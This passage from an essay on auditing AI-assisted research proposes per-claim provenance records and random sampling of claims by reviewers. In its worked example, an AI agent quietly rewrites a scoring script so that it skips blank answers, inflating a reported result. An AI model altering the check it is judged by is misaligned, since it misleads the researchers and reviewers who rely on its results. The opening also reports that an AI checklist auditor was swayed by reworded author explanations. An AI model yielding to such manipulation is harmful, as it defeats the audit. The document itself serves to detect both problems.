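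Authors' explanations influenced the agent. When the team repeated the audit on the ten papers, the agent flagged 58% of results as needing action from the authors if it had their completed checklists, and 72% if the checklists were blank. Some of that difference is probably useful, because the authors had explained real limits. But someone could also use such explanations to manipulate the audit. In an earlier test of an AI assistant that checks NeurIPS checklists, researchers got more favourable assessments by rewriting the explanations without changing the manuscripts.

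The table compares these rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | What goes into the record | Who fills it in | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Econometrics* declaration | Tool and reason | Authors | Nobody, from the declaration alone |
| ICLR section on AI use | Tasks done with AI | Authors | Nobody, from the section alone |
| NeurIPS audit trail | Drafts before and after AI edits | Authors, from saved versions | The organisers |
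| Declaration file | Tools, versions, tasks, rough share of the work | Authors | A program can check consistency, but not truth |
| AI Provenance Passport | Six domains, with restricted evidence | Authors, and reviewers and editors for their own AI use | Anyone allowed to see the restricted evidence |
| STAI-X checklist | Command, expected output and limits for each table or figure | Authors | An AI agent that runs the code, then human reviewers |
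| Logs and code | Commands, changes and outputs | Mostly software | An auditor who has the files |
| K-Veritas | Code, output and number of runs | Software | Anyone can check the signature, but not whether the experiment was sound |

Only the last three tie a record to a particular result, and they don't cover citations or conclusions.

### A minimal record for one claim

A record for a single claim needs four entries:

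1. **The producer.** This is the person or model that did the work, with the exact model version.
2. **The run and files.** For a citation, this is the passage in the cited work. For an interpretation, it is every result that bears on the claim, including any that count against it.
3. **The human who checked it.** "Nobody" has to be an acceptable answer.
4. **How they checked.** The entry should describe something that another person could repeat, which "reviewed and edited" does not.

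Suppose that the authors of the imaginary paper on cleaned training data had kept such records. These are the entries for three of its claims:

| | A number | A citation | An interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model trained on cleaned data answered 81% of the exam questions correctly | An earlier study found that a tenth of web pages are duplicates | Cleaning the training data makes small models better at medicine |
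| Producer | AI agent, version 3.2 | AI agent, version 3.2 | AI agent, version 3.2, wrote the draft; the researcher reworded it |
| Run and files | Average of runs 41, 44 and 47, out of 60 started; "overall accuracy" in each result file; scoring script, second version | Saved copy of the study, page 4 | The six reported runs; scores in every branch of medicine, including surgery, where cleaning made no difference; list of the 54 other runs |
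| Who checked | Researcher | Head of laboratory | Researcher |
| How | Recalculated the average from the three result files; did not read the scoring script | Found the study in a database; did not read page 4 | Compared the scores in every branch; did not look at the other 54 runs |

The researcher's check of the 81% would have caught a misattributed number. But the record also shows that the agent rewrote the scoring script and that the researcher never read it. A reviewer who opens the script will find that it skips blank answers.

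Checking the citation takes even less time. The head of the laboratory confirmed that the study exists, so the reference isn't made up, but it could still be misleading. The reviewer might find on page 4 that a tenth of pages were duplicates in one collection of news sites, which is much narrower than the whole web.

The interpretation can't be right or wrong in quite the same way, but a reviewer who sees the surgery scores can ask the authors to claim only that cleaning raised scores on this exam, mainly in pharmacology.

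The interpretation also comes from both the agent and the researcher. Recording who did what, in order, and keeping the draft from before the researcher changed it is more useful than guessing a percentage for each. If the two exchanged 40 versions and nobody can now separate their contributions, the authors should say so. The reviewer can then treat the interpretation as the agent's work unless someone has checked it.

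One objection to requiring these records is the time they would take. At three minutes per claim, a paper with 100 claims would need five hours of record-keeping. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a system that its designers used to record their own AI-assisted writing, and many entries in the first reported readings were missing or undefined. Busy researchers who had no part in designing such a system are unlikely to keep more complete records.

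Software should therefore fill in the first two entries while the agent works, as Google's ScientistOne does when it tags numbers with lines of its log. The human would add only who checked the claim and how. If that takes 30 seconds per claim, 100 claims would take 50 minutes. The total would be lower if the list includes many unchecked claims, as is likely, because entering "nobody" is quicker. Journals would have to avoid rejecting papers for that answer, because authors would soon learn to enter a name even when nobody had checked the claim.

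Confidential material is harder to handle, because the files behind a claim may contain patients' data or a company's code, and prompts can reveal ideas for the next paper. Sharing only a hash would keep this material private, but a reviewer couldn't use it to check the claim. *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading* quotes one journal's policy, under which the journal may ask authors for their prompts and outputs, and may reject or retract a paper if they can't provide them. This keeps prompts private unless the editor has a reason to look. For patients' data, the journal could appoint one auditor with permission to see the files, and publish a list of the claims the auditor checked.

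Keita and Homan suggest a minimal tier of record for companies, with only final scores, times, software versions and random seeds. That would protect trade secrets, but it might leave out much that a reviewer needs, such as the scoring script.

### Checking a sample

A reviewer doesn't have to check all 100 claims. If a share p of the claims is bad, and the reviewer checks n of them at random, then:

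> probability of finding at least one bad claim = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A claim is "bad" here if the files or the cited work don't support it. When p is 10%, each check has a 90% chance of landing on a good claim. The chance that 22 checks all do so is 0.9^22, or about 10%, so the reviewer has about a 90% chance of finding at least one bad claim.

| Share of claims that are bad | Chance that 22 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
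|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 68% | 45 |
| 2% | 36% | 114 |
| 1% | 20% | 230 |

If the records let a reviewer check a claim in three minutes, a sample of 22 claims takes just over an hour. Without records, finding the right file could take half an hour per claim, and the same sample would take 11 hours. Three reviewers could also divide the claims among themselves.

The calculation assumes that the paper has many more claims than the reviewer checks, but this matters less than the other assumptions. If the paper has 100 claims, ten of them bad, the chance of finding at least one bad claim rises slightly to 93%, because the reviewer never draws the same claim twice.

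This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad claim. If they recognise only 70% of them, p is effectively 7% instead of 10%, and the chance of finding one falls to 80%.

**The reviewer never faults a good claim.** A reviewer who wrongly faults 5% of good claims would find a "bad" claim in 68% of perfect papers, so the reviewer should ask the authors about a suspicious claim before counting it as bad.

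The editor should draw a random sample of claims after the authors have submitted the paper and its records. If authors know which 22 claims a reviewer will check, they will make sure that those 22 are right. Checking every number in one table saves the reviewer time, but it isn't random sampling, and all the mistakes may be in another table.

**The list of claims is complete.** Authors could leave an awkward claim out of the records. If the journal required records only for work done by AI, authors might also omit claims innocently, and readers might assume that a person had carefully checked everything without a label. To avoid this, the journal should require records for human work too, and draw its sample of claims from the paper's text. A claim with no record then fails the check until the authors supply one.

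Authors could also dilute the list with trivial but true claims, such as software versions and dates. If 10% of 100 claims are bad, adding 100 trivial ones would halve the share of bad claims, p, to 5%. The chance of finding a bad claim in 22 checks would drop from 90% to 68%. An editor can prevent this by sampling only from results and citations.

A clean sample doesn't show that a paper is free of errors. If a paper has 100 claims and the only bad one is the headline result, a random sample of 22 will miss it 78% of the time. It makes sense to check every claim in the abstract first, then sample the rest.

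When a check fails, the record helps the reviewer decide what to check next. If the 81% turns out to be the pharmacology score, the reviewer would next check the other numbers the agent copied from the same file, but if no run produced the 81%, every result in the paper needs checking.

Sampling is also the best defence against records that authors fill in for show. An author who writes "recalculated the average from the three result files" without doing it risks being caught, because a reviewer may recalculate it and get 74% instead of the reported figure.

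### Who could enforce each requirement

A journal's submission system or a preprint server could refuse papers with empty records, since this check needs no human time, but it would not stop anyone from entering nonsense.

Editors and conference organisers could draw the sample and refuse to publish until the authors have answered for the claims that failed. STAI-X did something similar with 36 accepted papers. A conference with 60,000 submissions would also have to check only accepted papers, perhaps with an AI agent making the first pass.

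Journals have much less power over how researchers keep their logs, because they first hear of a project when it is over. A university can have its computing cluster record every job, and a funder can make such records a condition of a grant. Developers of research agents could have their software record by default the model version and the files behind each claim. Luo and colleagues also want developers to release the logs and code that their systems produce.

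Keita and Homan propose that conferences introduce signed run records in stages, first as an option that earns a badge, then as something reviewers expect, and finally as a requirement. They estimate this would take three to eight years. In the final stage, conferences would reject papers without a signed record or examine them more closely. But elsewhere they write that a paper without one can still be accepted, and that verification should only inform reviewers' judgement, so they seem undecided about how strict to be. They want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard, and several separate services to sign the records, so that no single organisation decides which results count.

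If an author knowingly makes a false entry, a journal can retract the paper, but only the author's employer can easily interview colleagues and search their computers. arXiv's ban would be a suitable penalty for a record that is obviously invented.

A company's internal research has no journal editor, but the head of a laboratory could refuse to accept a safety report until every claim in it has a record. This would be in the laboratory's own interest, because it could use the same records to find the claims that a faulty model touched. But the company would be checking itself, and a manager who wants to release a model next week may not press hard for the missing entries. An outside evaluator such as METR could draw the sample of claims to check instead, if the company let it choose from the full, unredacted report and open the files behind the sampled claims.
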